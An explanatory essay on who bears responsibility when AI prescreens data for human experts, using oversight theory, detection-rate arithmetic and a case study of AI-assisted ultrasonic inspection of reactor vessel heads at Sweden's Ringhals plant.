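# Human responsibility when AI assists experts in inspection and security work

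## What it means for an expert to remain responsible

Experts who inspect equipment, screen images, write technical reports or defend computer networks now often work with artificial intelligence (AI) that goes through the data before they do, drafts their findings or recommends an action. Laws, regulators and professional bodies mostly apply the principle that a human expert remains responsible for the decision. How much this principle achieves depends on what the expert can see and change, how well the person and the software perform together, and who is held accountable when they miss something.

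Suppose an inspector checks welds in a power station with ultrasound, which sends sound pulses into metal and records the echoes. A single weld can produce thousands of echo images. An AI system goes through them and marks those that look like cracks. The inspector examines the marks, attributes most of them to the harmless shape of the weld, and signs a report that the weld is sound. Months later, the weld leaks. The stored recording contains a faint echo from a crack, in an image that the AI system did not mark and the inspector did not open.

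### Four senses of "responsible"

Whether the inspector is responsible for the leak depends on what "responsible" means. It can mean being assigned a task. The work order named the inspector, so examining the weld was the inspector's job, whatever the software did. It can also mean helping to cause the outcome. By signing, the inspector returned the weld to service and so contributed to the leak, but so did the software's miss, the alarm threshold that the vendor chose, and the plant's rule that inspectors may skip unmarked images. Often people mean that somebody has to answer for the outcome by explaining the decision and accepting blame if the explanation is poor. Lawyers usually mean liability, which is a duty to pay compensation or exposure to a penalty.

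In practice, someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. Under strict liability, which requires no fault, a company can owe compensation even when nobody deserves blame. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that some forms of liability require only simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A plant that writes "the inspector remains responsible" into its procedures assigns the inspector a task, but doing so does not give the inspector the knowledge or opportunity needed for blame to be fair.

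Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Answerability means being in a position to explain or justify an action. Accountability means meeting the conditions of knowledge and control that make blame or praise fair. Attributability concerns whether the action expresses the person's own values. In an example Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, a personnel manager called Herbert rejects an applicant because an accredited AI system, which is biased against Black women, advised it. Herbert has the task and the final authority, but on Kozlovski's analysis he is not directly responsible in any of the three ways. He has no way of knowing that the system is biased and his decision discriminatory, he can explain only that he followed the advice, and the rejection reveals nothing about his values.

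The weld inspector is in a better position than Herbert, because an inspector can judge the echo by training and experience. But this is true only of the echoes the inspector gets to see.

### How much of the data the human sees

Five working arrangements recur in inspection and security work. They appear below in order of how much of the data the human sees before the result takes effect, from most to least.

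In independent double reading, two readers examine all the data without seeing each other's results. Either reader can be a person or a machine. Somebody then compares the results and settles the disagreements. When one reader is software, the inspector still examines all the data without its help before the comparison.

A plant can instead show the AI's marks on the screen while the inspector still reads every image. The marks draw the inspector's eye, and reading everything takes time and patience. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had psychologists and computer scientists check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. The participants often went through every test in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

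Prescreening removes most of that work. The AI examines all the data first and directs the expert to the parts it flags, and the expert may or may not review the rest. In the weld example, the inspector could have opened the other images with a click but did not. Alarm-only viewing is the strict form of prescreening, in which the person sees an item only if the machine raises an alarm.

When a human is on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. For example, security software disconnects a suspect computer from the network and notifies an analyst. The analyst can reconnect the computer, but by then it has already been offline.

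| Arrangement | What the human sees | What happens to a flaw that the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double reading | All the data, without the AI's result | The human can still find it |
| AI marks on data read in full | All the data, with the AI's marks | The human can still find it, unless the marks draw attention elsewhere |
| Prescreening | The flagged parts, and the rest if time and rules allow | The human finds it only by looking beyond the flags |
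| Alarm-only viewing | Only items with an alarm | No human sees it |
| Human on the loop | The AI's actions as they happen, or a summary of them | It stands unless the human notices in time |

"Human in the loop" means that an AI output takes effect only after a person has decided on it. Under alarm-only viewing, where people see only the items the machine flags, this is true of alarms but not of clearances, which take effect without a human decision. An operator can therefore truthfully claim that a human decides on every alarm, even though no one has looked at most of the items.

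### What each arrangement does to the hit rate

The hit rate is the share of real flaws that an inspection detects. Suppose the AI finds 95% of flaws and the inspector, reading everything unaided, finds 90%. Suppose also that the two err independently, so the inspector is just as likely to spot a flaw the AI missed as one it found. Out of 1,000 flaws, the results would be as follows.

| | Inspector finds | Inspector misses | Total |
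|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| AI misses | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the inspector sees only flagged data and has to confirm each flag, a flaw reaches the report only when both the software and the inspector find it. That happens for at most 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of flaws, which is fewer than either would find alone. If both read all the data independently and either can raise a flaw, the report includes 1 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 99.5% of flaws. Out of 1,000 flaws, the second arrangement catches 140 more. The inspector and the software have the same skill in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the plant combines them.

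*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to reduce harm. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, a person relies on the AI when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, well enough that the pair outperforms either member alone. With these numbers, double reading achieves synergy, while prescreening performs worse than its weaker member alone.

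Prescreening would match the inspector working alone if the share of flaws the inspector finds in flagged data rose to about 94.7% (0.90 ÷ 0.95). This could happen, because an inspector with a hundred images can spend more time on each than one with thousands. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the preselection of outputs among the design features that can help a human overseer. It also describes conformal prediction, in which a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set holds a single answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this restriction improved joint accuracy. But conformal prediction comes with a stated probability that the correct answer is still in the set when the person sees it. A plant that adopts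 prescreening needs an equivalent figure, so it has to measure the inspector's hit rate on flagged data instead of assuming it.

The assumption of independence often fails. A small crack at an awkward angle returns a weak echo, so it is hard for both the software and the inspector to detect. If the developers trained the AI on images that human inspectors labelled, it also tends to miss what those inspectors missed. Suppose the inspector would find only 25 of the AI's 50 missed flaws, instead of 45, while still finding 900 overall. Double reading then finds 975 flaws and prescreening finds 875. If the inspector misses every flaw that the AI misses, the figures become 950 and 900.

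So overlap between the errors hurts double reading and helps prescreening. In this example, the flaws that both find and the flaws that at least one finds always add up to 1,850, so whatever one arrangement gains, the other loses. But overlap can't raise prescreening above 900, the number of flaws the inspector finds alone. To exceed that, the inspector would have to read the flagged images better.

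Double reading also produces more false alarms. If the AI flags 5% of harmless images and the inspector flags 2%, again independently, then at least one of them flags 6.9% of harmless images, while both flag only 0.1%. Somebody has to check every image that either of them flags. If a third person settles the disagreements and sometimes rejects a real flaw, the hit rate falls below 99.5%. A plant can accept the extra work where a missed crack is far worse than a needless repair, but a checkpoint with a queue of passengers has less room to do so.

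### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a screening system is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose 10,000 items pass through a system and 10 are threats. If the system has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags) of 5%, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones (5% of 9,990). Its PPV is therefore 9 out of roughly 509, or about 1.8%.

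In symbols, with p for the share of items that are threats, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

PPV = p·h ÷ (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Raising the hit rate barely helps, because a system that caught all ten threats would still have a PPV of only about 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% lifts the PPV to about 15%, and so does a tenfold rise in the number of threats. A vendor's hit rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what an operator's shift will be like, and a PPV measured on a test set where half the items are threats does not carry over to an airport or a company network.

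About one in 57 of these alarms is a real threat. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 98% of the time and would let all nine threats through. The tenth threat is among some 9,500 items that raised no alarm, so a reviewer who sees only the alarms cannot find it, however diligent they are.

### Automation bias and fading attention

People's hit rates vary, and the software itself changes how they search, but both calculations treat the human's hit rate as fixed, like the sensitivity of a probe.

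Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to stop looking when the machine gives none, despite other evidence to the contrary. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. An inspector who accepts a mark on a harmless echo makes an error of commission, while the inspector who left the unmarked images closed made an error of omission if the rules expected a look. Sterz and colleagues use an older definition, in which the automated result serves as a shortcut that replaces vigilant searching. They add that the bias is most likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for some time, the habit can become what the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Manzey called learned carelessness. Trials in cancer screening have measured how much incorrect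 AI advice lowers the accuracy of experienced readers.

Attention also fades when people have no bias towards machines. Over a long watch they detect fewer signals, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Visual search has a separate prevalence effect. When targets are rare, searchers tend to give up sooner and answer "nothing there" more readily, so they miss a larger share of the targets that do appear. Prescreening should help because it concentrates the real threats. In the example above, it raises their share from 0.1% of all items to 1.8% of the items that the person views. But the reviewer still sees more than fifty harmless items for every threat.

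One remedy is to require people to think about a case for a while before deciding, which makes them rely somewhat less on the system's output but also like the system less. A stricter version withholds the AI's result until the expert has reached a judgement, which comes close to independent double reading. Exposing overseers to deliberate system errors during training can help them catch such errors later. Sterz and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed: operators have caught automated errors in a number of studies, but training and displaying confidence scores have not helped consistently.

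### Four conditions for effective oversight

The same authors turn these observations into a test. They see the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions.

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or to its effects. The inspector needs to be able to reject a mark, add a finding that the software did not make, and keep the weld out of service. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.
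- Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect. It has to be enough for the purpose.
- Self-control means that the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
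- Fitting intentions are present when the person actually wants to reduce the risk. An inspector whose bonus depends on a short shutdown has a reason to want something else.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This definition should not be read as a legal one, because legal concepts of responsibility vary between fields of law and between countries. The EU's AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

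On this account, an inspector limited to alarm-only viewing would not be morally responsible for missing the unmarked crack in the weld, because the inspector could not have known about it. Signing off would not change that. Responsibility would lie with whoever had the knowledge and the power to prevent the miss, perhaps the manager who introduced the arrangement knowing the software's miss rate. Several people can meet these conditions and share the responsibility. Under ordinary prescreening, where the inspector could have opened the image, the inspector's responsibility depends on whether they had time to open it and a reason to think it necessary.

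The account's weak point is that Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague, because different tasks need different degrees of knowledge and power. They do not try to settle how much is enough in a given setting, which is exactly what the parties will dispute after an accident. The account is more useful beforehand, as a list of ways in which oversight can fail unnoticed. For instance, an employer may try to strengthen accountability by requiring a written justification each time an expert overrides the software, but the extra paperwork can teach experts not to override it.

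### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions apply to a person, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set conditions for when a whole system of people, software and procedures is under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may be able to press a button but lack the information or the options that matter.

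Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would not have held it had it been false. So a system that gives the right output meets the condition only if it would have given a different output had the relevant facts been different. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but somebody noticed that it was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A crack detector could go wrong in the same way if all the cracked pieces in its training data came from one scanner. It might pass every test on recordings from that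 scanner without responding to cracks at all.

Tracing, the other condition, requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander will deal with them, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then satisfies the condition, although everyone has acted in an understandable and even reasonable way. The same problem can arise when a software vendor knows which cracks the detector misses but an inspector signs for the weld. As Kozlovski reads the condition, tracing fails if a company arbitrarily designates a safety driver or an engineer as the responsible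 person. That person needs training for the role and the technical means to carry it out.

Critics have focused on the tracking condition, which leaves open whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between near and distant reasons, and stresses that a system can follow the near ones perfectly while failing the distant ones. For example, a detector that reliably reduces the number of images to review serves the inspector's wish to finish the shift, but may do nothing for the purpose of inspecting welds. Kozlovski objects that reasons do not always single out one best action. Given a faint, ambiguous echo, careful people could choose either to repair the weld, which exposes workers to radiation, or to leave it alone, which carries some risk of a leak. A system that returns one verdict hides this choice. From the engineering side, *Principles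 and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* objects that the concept of meaningful human control gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical practice.

### The responsibility gap

Perhaps in some cases nobody meets the conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) named this problem. Matthias starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of a conventional machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. By switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for using it within that specification. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

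A machine that learns breaks this chain. It changes its own rules during operation, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, and the operator has no reliable specification to work from. Neither has enough control to be justly held responsible. One of Matthias's examples is a system that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false positives, and Matthias asks who is responsible when it diagnoses a healthy person with cancer. In a footnote, he rejects the obvious answer that a human expert should verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The machine is meant for places that have no such expert, and if an expert could accompany every machine, nobody would need the machine.

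In reactor inspection and baggage screening, the law or the employer requires an expert, but that expert doesn't necessarily read all the data. An AI that saves no expert time has to justify its cost by finding more, and many buyers want it to save time. It saves time because experts don't read some of the data, and no expert verifies the AI's work on that data, just as in a remote clinic that has no expert.

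The strongest reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for something they could not control at the time because of a choice they made earlier. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, having chosen to drink knowing that a drive lay ahead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this reasoning across several people, so responsibility for a failure that the operator could not prevent may lie with designers or with those who put the system into use. The reply is especially strong for software that stays fixed once it enters service. Matthias concedes that one can test a neural network by feeding it examples and observing the output, even though nobody can read off what it has learned. Qualification uses this kind of test to prove formally, usually on test pieces with known flaws, that an inspection procedure, its equipment and its personnel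 perform as required. A plant that deploys a detector after seeing it miss 5% of the test flaws has made a decision about those misses, and somebody can answer for that decision.

The reply depends on the tests resembling the work. If cracks in service differ from the ones in the test pieces, or if the vendor updates the model after qualification, the measured figure no longer describes the system in use, and the plant knows less than its paperwork suggests. Philosophers still disagree about whether true responsibility gaps exist, but an organisation can create something very like one by neglecting to find out how its software performs.

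### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people tend to fill a responsibility gap by blaming the nearest human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish argued that the operator of a complex automated system protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over what happened. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. An expert who signs for data that software has filtered could easily end up in the same position. Gaube and colleagues also warn of oversight structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

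In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people experience a loss of control. They asked 274 participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available, or only four, two or one, and greyed out the others as unsafe. Participants could also reject all the actions. In the last flight every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

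Participants given a single action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. The groups given two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so a designer can apparently remove bad options without weakening the sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, so this hardly counted as a real choice. However, the single-action group also made better decisions, while the groups with two or four actions did no better than the group with six. In this task, restricting the options therefore improved safety only when it left the human with effectively nothing to decide. The participants were lay people in a simulation, and the study measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how much responsibility they deserved. An expert with a professional licence at stake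 might feel responsible even without a real choice.

The best answer to Elish is that an expert has more responsibility than a bystander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people have a duty to check, before starting a task, whether their working environment will let them do what they ought to do. In their example, a pilot could have checked an automatic collision-avoidance system but did not, and the system later blocks the right manoeuvre. The pilot can bear responsibility for the collision despite having been helpless at the time. By the same reasoning, an inspector who signs month after month for images that nobody has opened is not excused simply because the software hid them.

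The same paper acknowledges that this duty has limits. A pilot relies on engineers, mechanics and earlier inspectors, and may be blameless if they failed to do their part. Designers owe the user a system that makes such a check possible without undue difficulty. The weld inspector's responsibility depends largely on facts that the signature does not record: whether the vendor disclosed which cracks the detector tends to miss, whether the plant allowed time to open unmarked images, and whether an inspector who refused to sign would have kept the job. If all three are true, the inspector is responsible for certifying the whole weld after looking at only part of the recording. If none are, the blame belongs with the people who decided what the inspector would see.

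## Ultrasonic inspection of nuclear reactors

The weld inspector in the example does much the same job as real analysts who read ultrasonic data from the lid of a reactor vessel. In 2025, the Ringhals power station in Sweden had an AI system go through this data before its analysts did. Swedish rules require formal proof that such an inspection works before a plant relies on it, so Ringhals also shows how much an operator can learn in advance about software that selects what an expert looks at.

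### Reading a reactor vessel head

In a pressurised water reactor, long metal tubes pass through openings in the vessel's thick steel lid, called the head, so that operators can control the nuclear reaction. A head has 60 to 80 of these openings, called penetrations, which must withstand intense heat and pressure. During a maintenance outage, a machine moves an ultrasonic probe over the inner surface of each penetration and records the echoes and the probe's position. Analysts then interpret the recording.

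EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) reports that inspecting one head produces the equivalent of about four miles of data, of which perhaps a quarter of an inch contains signals that deserve a closer look. (EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is an American non-profit that does research for the power industry.) The article describes analysts working in shifts around the clock, clicking through the data while the reactor stands idle. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has estimated that reading the data for one penetration takes about 90 minutes, or 105 hours for a head with 70 penetrations.

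The usual technique is time-of-flight diffraction, in which one probe sends a pulse and another receives it. Part of the sound travels just below the surface straight to the receiver, and the tips of a crack scatter another part. In an October 2022 technical brief, EPRI says its software looks for small arcs from crack tips and for breaks in the steady line left by the direct wave. The edge of a weld or a mark from manufacturing can also produce a suspicious signal, so the analyst has to notice the signal and then judge what caused it.

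### Cracks that analysts missed in the recordings

Either step can fail. Sanquist and Harrison (2021) studied two American cases for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*.

At the Shearon Harris plant, analysts read the data from the reactor head in 2012 and missed a 0.26-inch (7 mm) indication (a signal that may come from a flaw). Reviewers found it in the same data in May 2013. The root cause analysis concluded that the indication was hard to detect and that the plant's owner had done little that could have directly caused the miss. An NRC inspection report added that tight quarters, noise, distraction and fatigue from long hours may have contributed.

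At Palisades, a visual inspection in November 2018 found that the reactor head was leaking. A crack had been growing in one of the tubes for 12 years. Analysts had repeatedly attributed its signal to the shape of the metal because they did not believe cracks could start on the inner surface. Their training had focused on cracks on the outer surface. They also compared each recording only with the previous one, so they never saw how much the signal had grown over several inspections.

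Both plants used procedures qualified for finding such flaws, and no second analyst independently read the data in either case. Sanquist and Harrison describe the flaws as clearly visible in later reviews, although a reviewer who already suspects a crack has an easier task than an analyst partway through four miles of data.

AI prescreening would probably help more in a case like Shearon Harris than in one like Palisades. Fatigue doesn't affect software, so it can mark a faint signal as well at the end of a night shift as at the start. But the Palisades analysts already knew about their signal and had an explanation for it. A flag would have made them look at it again with the same explanation in mind.

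There is little research on the causes, despite the regulator's interest in them. Sanquist and Harrison found no earlier studies of how people interpret this kind of recording, so they interviewed seven examiners and drew on research on radiologists, who make errors in roughly 3.5 to 4% of imaging studies. They recommend a quiet room with controlled access, breaks, better shift patterns, more practice with feedback, and reading each set of data without interruption. One examiner told them that he started again whenever somebody interrupted him. They also recommend independent double reading, which one inspection company already used as standard. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) summarizes five years of this research and treats human error as a problem of the whole system, including scheduling, the accuracy of information and how examiners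 develop their skills.

An AI system could serve as the second reader, which would add a full reading without adding an analyst. The industry has mostly pursued prescreening instead, because outages are expensive and qualified analysts are becoming scarce.

### What qualification proves

The Swedish scheme builds on the work of the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines two kinds of evidence, practical trials on test pieces and a technical justification. Trials are open if the inspectors have information about the flaws beforehand, and blind if they do not. The technical justification is a written case that draws on physical reasoning, mathematical models, laboratory studies and experience from other plants.

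Trials alone rarely show that an inspection system is reliable enough, because they would need too many flaws. If a system finds all n flaws in a trial, and those flaws are a random sample of the ones it will encounter in service, one can be 95% confident only that its hit rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). Finding 10 out of 10 flaws supports a hit rate of at least 74%, 29 out of 29 supports 90%, and 299 out of 299 supports 99%. Inspection engineers therefore include especially difficult flaws in the trial and argue from physics that a method that finds them will also find the easier ones.

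This argument is weaker for software trained on examples. Such software can miss a crack that any inspector would notice, because its training data contained few like it. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), known as Recommended Practice 13, adapts the method to this problem. It treats rare flaw types in the training data as possible worst cases, and it calls for the technical justification to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. Developers must keep the final test data separate from the training data.

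Recommended Practice 13 also requires the software to stop learning before qualification starts. A second copy may keep learning from new inspections, but the plant cannot use its results until that copy has also been qualified. ENIQ recommends one blind trial instead of separate open and blind trials, and suggests including flaws smaller than the required size to see how much margin the software has.

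ENIQ advises monitoring false alarms once the software is in use. Unfamiliar data should cause more false alarms and more missed cracks, but the extra false alarms are likely to appear first because sound metal is far more common than cracked metal. A test that EPRI described in 2022 fits this pattern. The recordings came from an unnamed American plant where analysts had overlooked or misjudged cracks in several successive inspections, and most of the recordings were made with an inspection setup that was rare in the training data. The software flagged 13% of the data, well above its rate in other field data, and still flagged every flawed region. A rise in false alarms would be a less useful warning if the software classified unfamiliar cracks as ordinary sound metal.

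In Sweden, the plant's owner has to show that the inspection can reliably detect the flaws that might occur. Swedish nuclear power companies' *PBM2 Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2021) sets out who does what. The owner specifies which flaws the inspection must find and is responsible for ensuring that it meets the regulations. An accredited laboratory supplies the procedure, the equipment and the analysts. The Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC), an independent qualification body that the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority must approve, assesses all three. According to Hjern's *Qualification Process* (2022), SQC checks that a procedure leaves no room for free interpretation, so that anyone who follows it reaches the same conclusion.

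The size of flaw that an inspection must find depends on how fast cracks grow. If a tube is safe with a crack up to 8 mm deep, and a crack could deepen by 3 mm before the next inspection, the inspection has to find cracks of 5 mm. If its depth measurements can be off by 1 mm, the owner would set the target at 4 mm. After a clean result, the owner may assume that no crack is deeper than 5 mm and plan the next inspection on that basis. A missed crack of 6 mm could therefore exceed the safe depth before the next inspection.

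### Prescreening at Ringhals

EPRI and Trueflaw, a Finnish company, developed the AI system used at Ringhals. They trained it on recordings from retired reactor heads, new heads and test pieces. Real cracks were scarce, so they added virtual flaws, which are artificial crack signals inserted into recordings. The original recordings contained only cracks running along the tube, and they used virtual flaws to teach the system about cracks running around it. Its ability to find those cracks therefore depends heavily on how realistic the virtual flaws are.

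In a field trial at an American plant in 2022, EPRI's team and the plant's regular inspection company separately analysed data from 78 penetrations. The software flagged about 2% of the data, or 463 feet out of 4.4 miles, and the analysis took around four minutes per penetration. Both teams reached the same results, which is encouraging, but the comparison would not have revealed a crack that both had missed. Only about 13% of the flags were false calls with no identifiable cause in the tube. More than half came from weld edges or mechanical effects, which an inspector has to examine before dismissing. EPRI later reported an average flag rate of about 3% across its field trials.

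The software also kept flagging a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes during that trial, so the developers retrained it using three files from the plant's previous outage. This cut the flag rate from 5% to 2%. A plant with a qualified system can't improve it as quickly, because the retrained version would have to be qualified again.

Vattenfall, which operates Ringhals, wanted to shorten outages by having the software screen all the data before the analysts saw it. An EPRI manager called this "kind of an aggressive first step". According to EPRI Journal, the qualification and first use went as follows.

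1. The developers froze the model, so that the same data would always produce the same output.
2. Ringhals had no suitable test pieces, so EPRI shipped some from the United States. SQC evaluated and approved them.
3. The inspection went through an open qualification, using test pieces that the inspectors could study beforehand, and a blind one.
4. In the blind test, the software had to find every known flaw before the analysts could review any data. It did.
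5. The analysts received the flagged areas and also had access to the rest of the data. Everyone who took the test passed.
6. In the first of two outages, the analysts initially checked 100% of the data themselves, because they did not trust the software. Within several days they were confident that it was not missing anything.
7. In the second outage, the plant relied on the software from the start.

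Requiring the software to pass on its own before the analysts begin is a sensible safeguard, because a good combined result on a handful of test pieces could hide a weakness in the software.

The analysts' own rechecking provides little evidence of how often the software misses cracks. If a reactor head contains no cracks, a full recheck will find no misses, however poor the software's hit rate is. EPRI Journal does not report that the analysts found any cracks at Ringhals. Their recheck could still have exposed a gross malfunction, and it showed them what kinds of signal the software ignores. The blind trial is better evidence of the miss rate, but its strength depends on how many flaws it contained and how closely they resembled cracks in service.

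The test may also overstate how well analysts perform with the software in practice, because test pieces contain many flaws. When EPRI ran the software on a large collection of qualification data, it flagged between 13% and 59% of each data set, and many of the flags were correct. An analyst in a plant sees fewer flags, and nearly all of them are harmless. The prevalence effect could then lead analysts to dismiss a real crack more readily during an outage than during a test.

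These details come from the developers. *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, in the magazine of the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, closely follows Trueflaw's press release, *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (PR Newswire, 2025). Neither SQC nor the Swedish regulator appears to have published its own account. The Swedish scheme requires the qualification body to keep test specimens, documents and results confidential, so the lack of one need not mean that they had doubts. Confidentiality keeps candidates from preparing for the specific flaws in future blind tests, but it also means that outsiders can't check how many flaws the software had to find.

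### A test by an outside laboratory

PNNL has published an independent evaluation of another Trueflaw model, which inspects dissimilar metal welds. These welds join parts made of different metals, such as a vessel nozzle and a pipe, and are hard to inspect because analysts must review recordings from many beam angles. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) ran the model on scans of test welds, most of which contained cracks made by repeated heating and cooling. An inspector with the highest level of certification compared every mark the model made with the known flaws. Multiple marks on the same flaw counted as one.

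The model found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that there were about 40. With so few flaws, the 95% bounds on the detection rate are wide, from 81.5% to 99.2%. The model's precision, or positive predictive value, was 0.44, which implies about 47 false calls alongside the 37 correct detections.

Elen and colleagues also report a false-call probability of 44%, which is a different measure from the model's precision of 0.44. That precision means that 56% of the model's calls were false. The slides define false-call probability only as the likelihood that flaws are "incorrectly identified within the inspection". In studies of inspection reliability, the term usually refers to the chance that a section of material without flaws triggers a call. Neither figure predicts what analysts would see in a plant, where flaws are much rarer than in test pieces.

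The updated model that PNNL received in the summer of 2025 found all the flaws but raised more false calls than the first, as Elen reported in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. It may have found more flaws partly because it flagged more overall. A perfect score on about 40 flaws supports a hit rate of at least roughly 93% with 95% confidence, if the test was still blind. If the developer had learned which flaws the first model missed and adjusted the new one to find them, the second result would be weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar welds. PNNL has not reported whether it shared that information.

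The software used at Ringhals was a different model for a different component, so these figures do not measure its performance. PNNL listed evaluating models for reactor head penetrations as future work. But the results show why independent test pieces matter. A Trueflaw presentation, Teknologiateollisuus' *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia*, records that the company's model for dissimilar metal welds had performed satisfactorily on qualification data in 2022. Three years later, a version of it missed three flaws in test pieces at another laboratory.

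The same PNNL slides describe a more extreme example, an experimental model that researchers trained on a steel plate with saw cuts and then tested on a pipe with real cracks. It missed all 128 images that showed a flaw and correctly passed all 352 that did not. Because its overall accuracy was 73%, an operator who saw only that figure might have thought that the model needed some improvement, when it was useless for this pipe.

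### What the analyst's signature covers

ASNT's report on Ringhals states that "human experts still have the final say". EPRI's 2022 brief states more precisely that the qualified inspector remains responsible for the final decision on the flagged indications. Neither statement addresses responsibility for a crack in the roughly 97% of the data that is not flagged.

ENIQ addresses this gap directly. Recommended Practice 13 distinguishes four uses of machine learning by how much of the analysis people still do.

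| Use of the software | What the analyst reads | Who covers the unflagged data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check on the human analysis | All the data | The analyst |
| Alerts during the human analysis | All the data, with alerts | The analyst |
| Replacement for part of the human analysis | The flagged areas | The software |
| Fully autonomous analysis | None of it | The software |

ENIQ wants the software to be qualified in all four cases, because even a supposedly separate check can influence the analyst. The first days at Ringhals resemble the case in the second row, and the second outage resembles the case in the third. In that third case, ENIQ writes, responsibility for areas without indications "is taken over by the ML model".

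That can be true only if "responsibility" means doing a task. Software can examine an area, but it cannot explain a decision to a regulator or pay compensation, and blaming it would serve no purpose, so the people who deployed it have to answer for its misses. Under the Swedish scheme, the plant's owner is legally required to ensure a proper inspection, the accredited laboratory supplies the procedure that allows analysts to skip unflagged data, and SQC confirms that the procedure works. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* places responsibility for inspection outcomes with "qualified personnel and organisations", not with the inspector alone, which leaves room for this division.

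An analyst who signs after reading the flagged data can honestly confirm that the recording was complete, that the approved version of the software processed it, and that the report describes the flagged signals correctly. The further claim that the whole head is free of dangerous cracks depends on the qualification, which is somebody else's evidence. The analyst cannot personally vouch for that evidence unless SQC or the developer has disclosed which flaws the software has difficulty detecting.

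Analysts have always relied on instruments that miss some cracks. Nobody blames them when an ultrasonic probe misses a crack at an unfavourable angle, because the recording contains no echo for them to read. An inspection company could argue that the software is another instrument with known limits, but the comparison is only partly right, because a crack that the software misses may be plainly visible in a recording that the analyst is allowed and, in principle, able to open. After a leak, investigators would find the crack there, as they did at Palisades, and would ask why nobody had looked.

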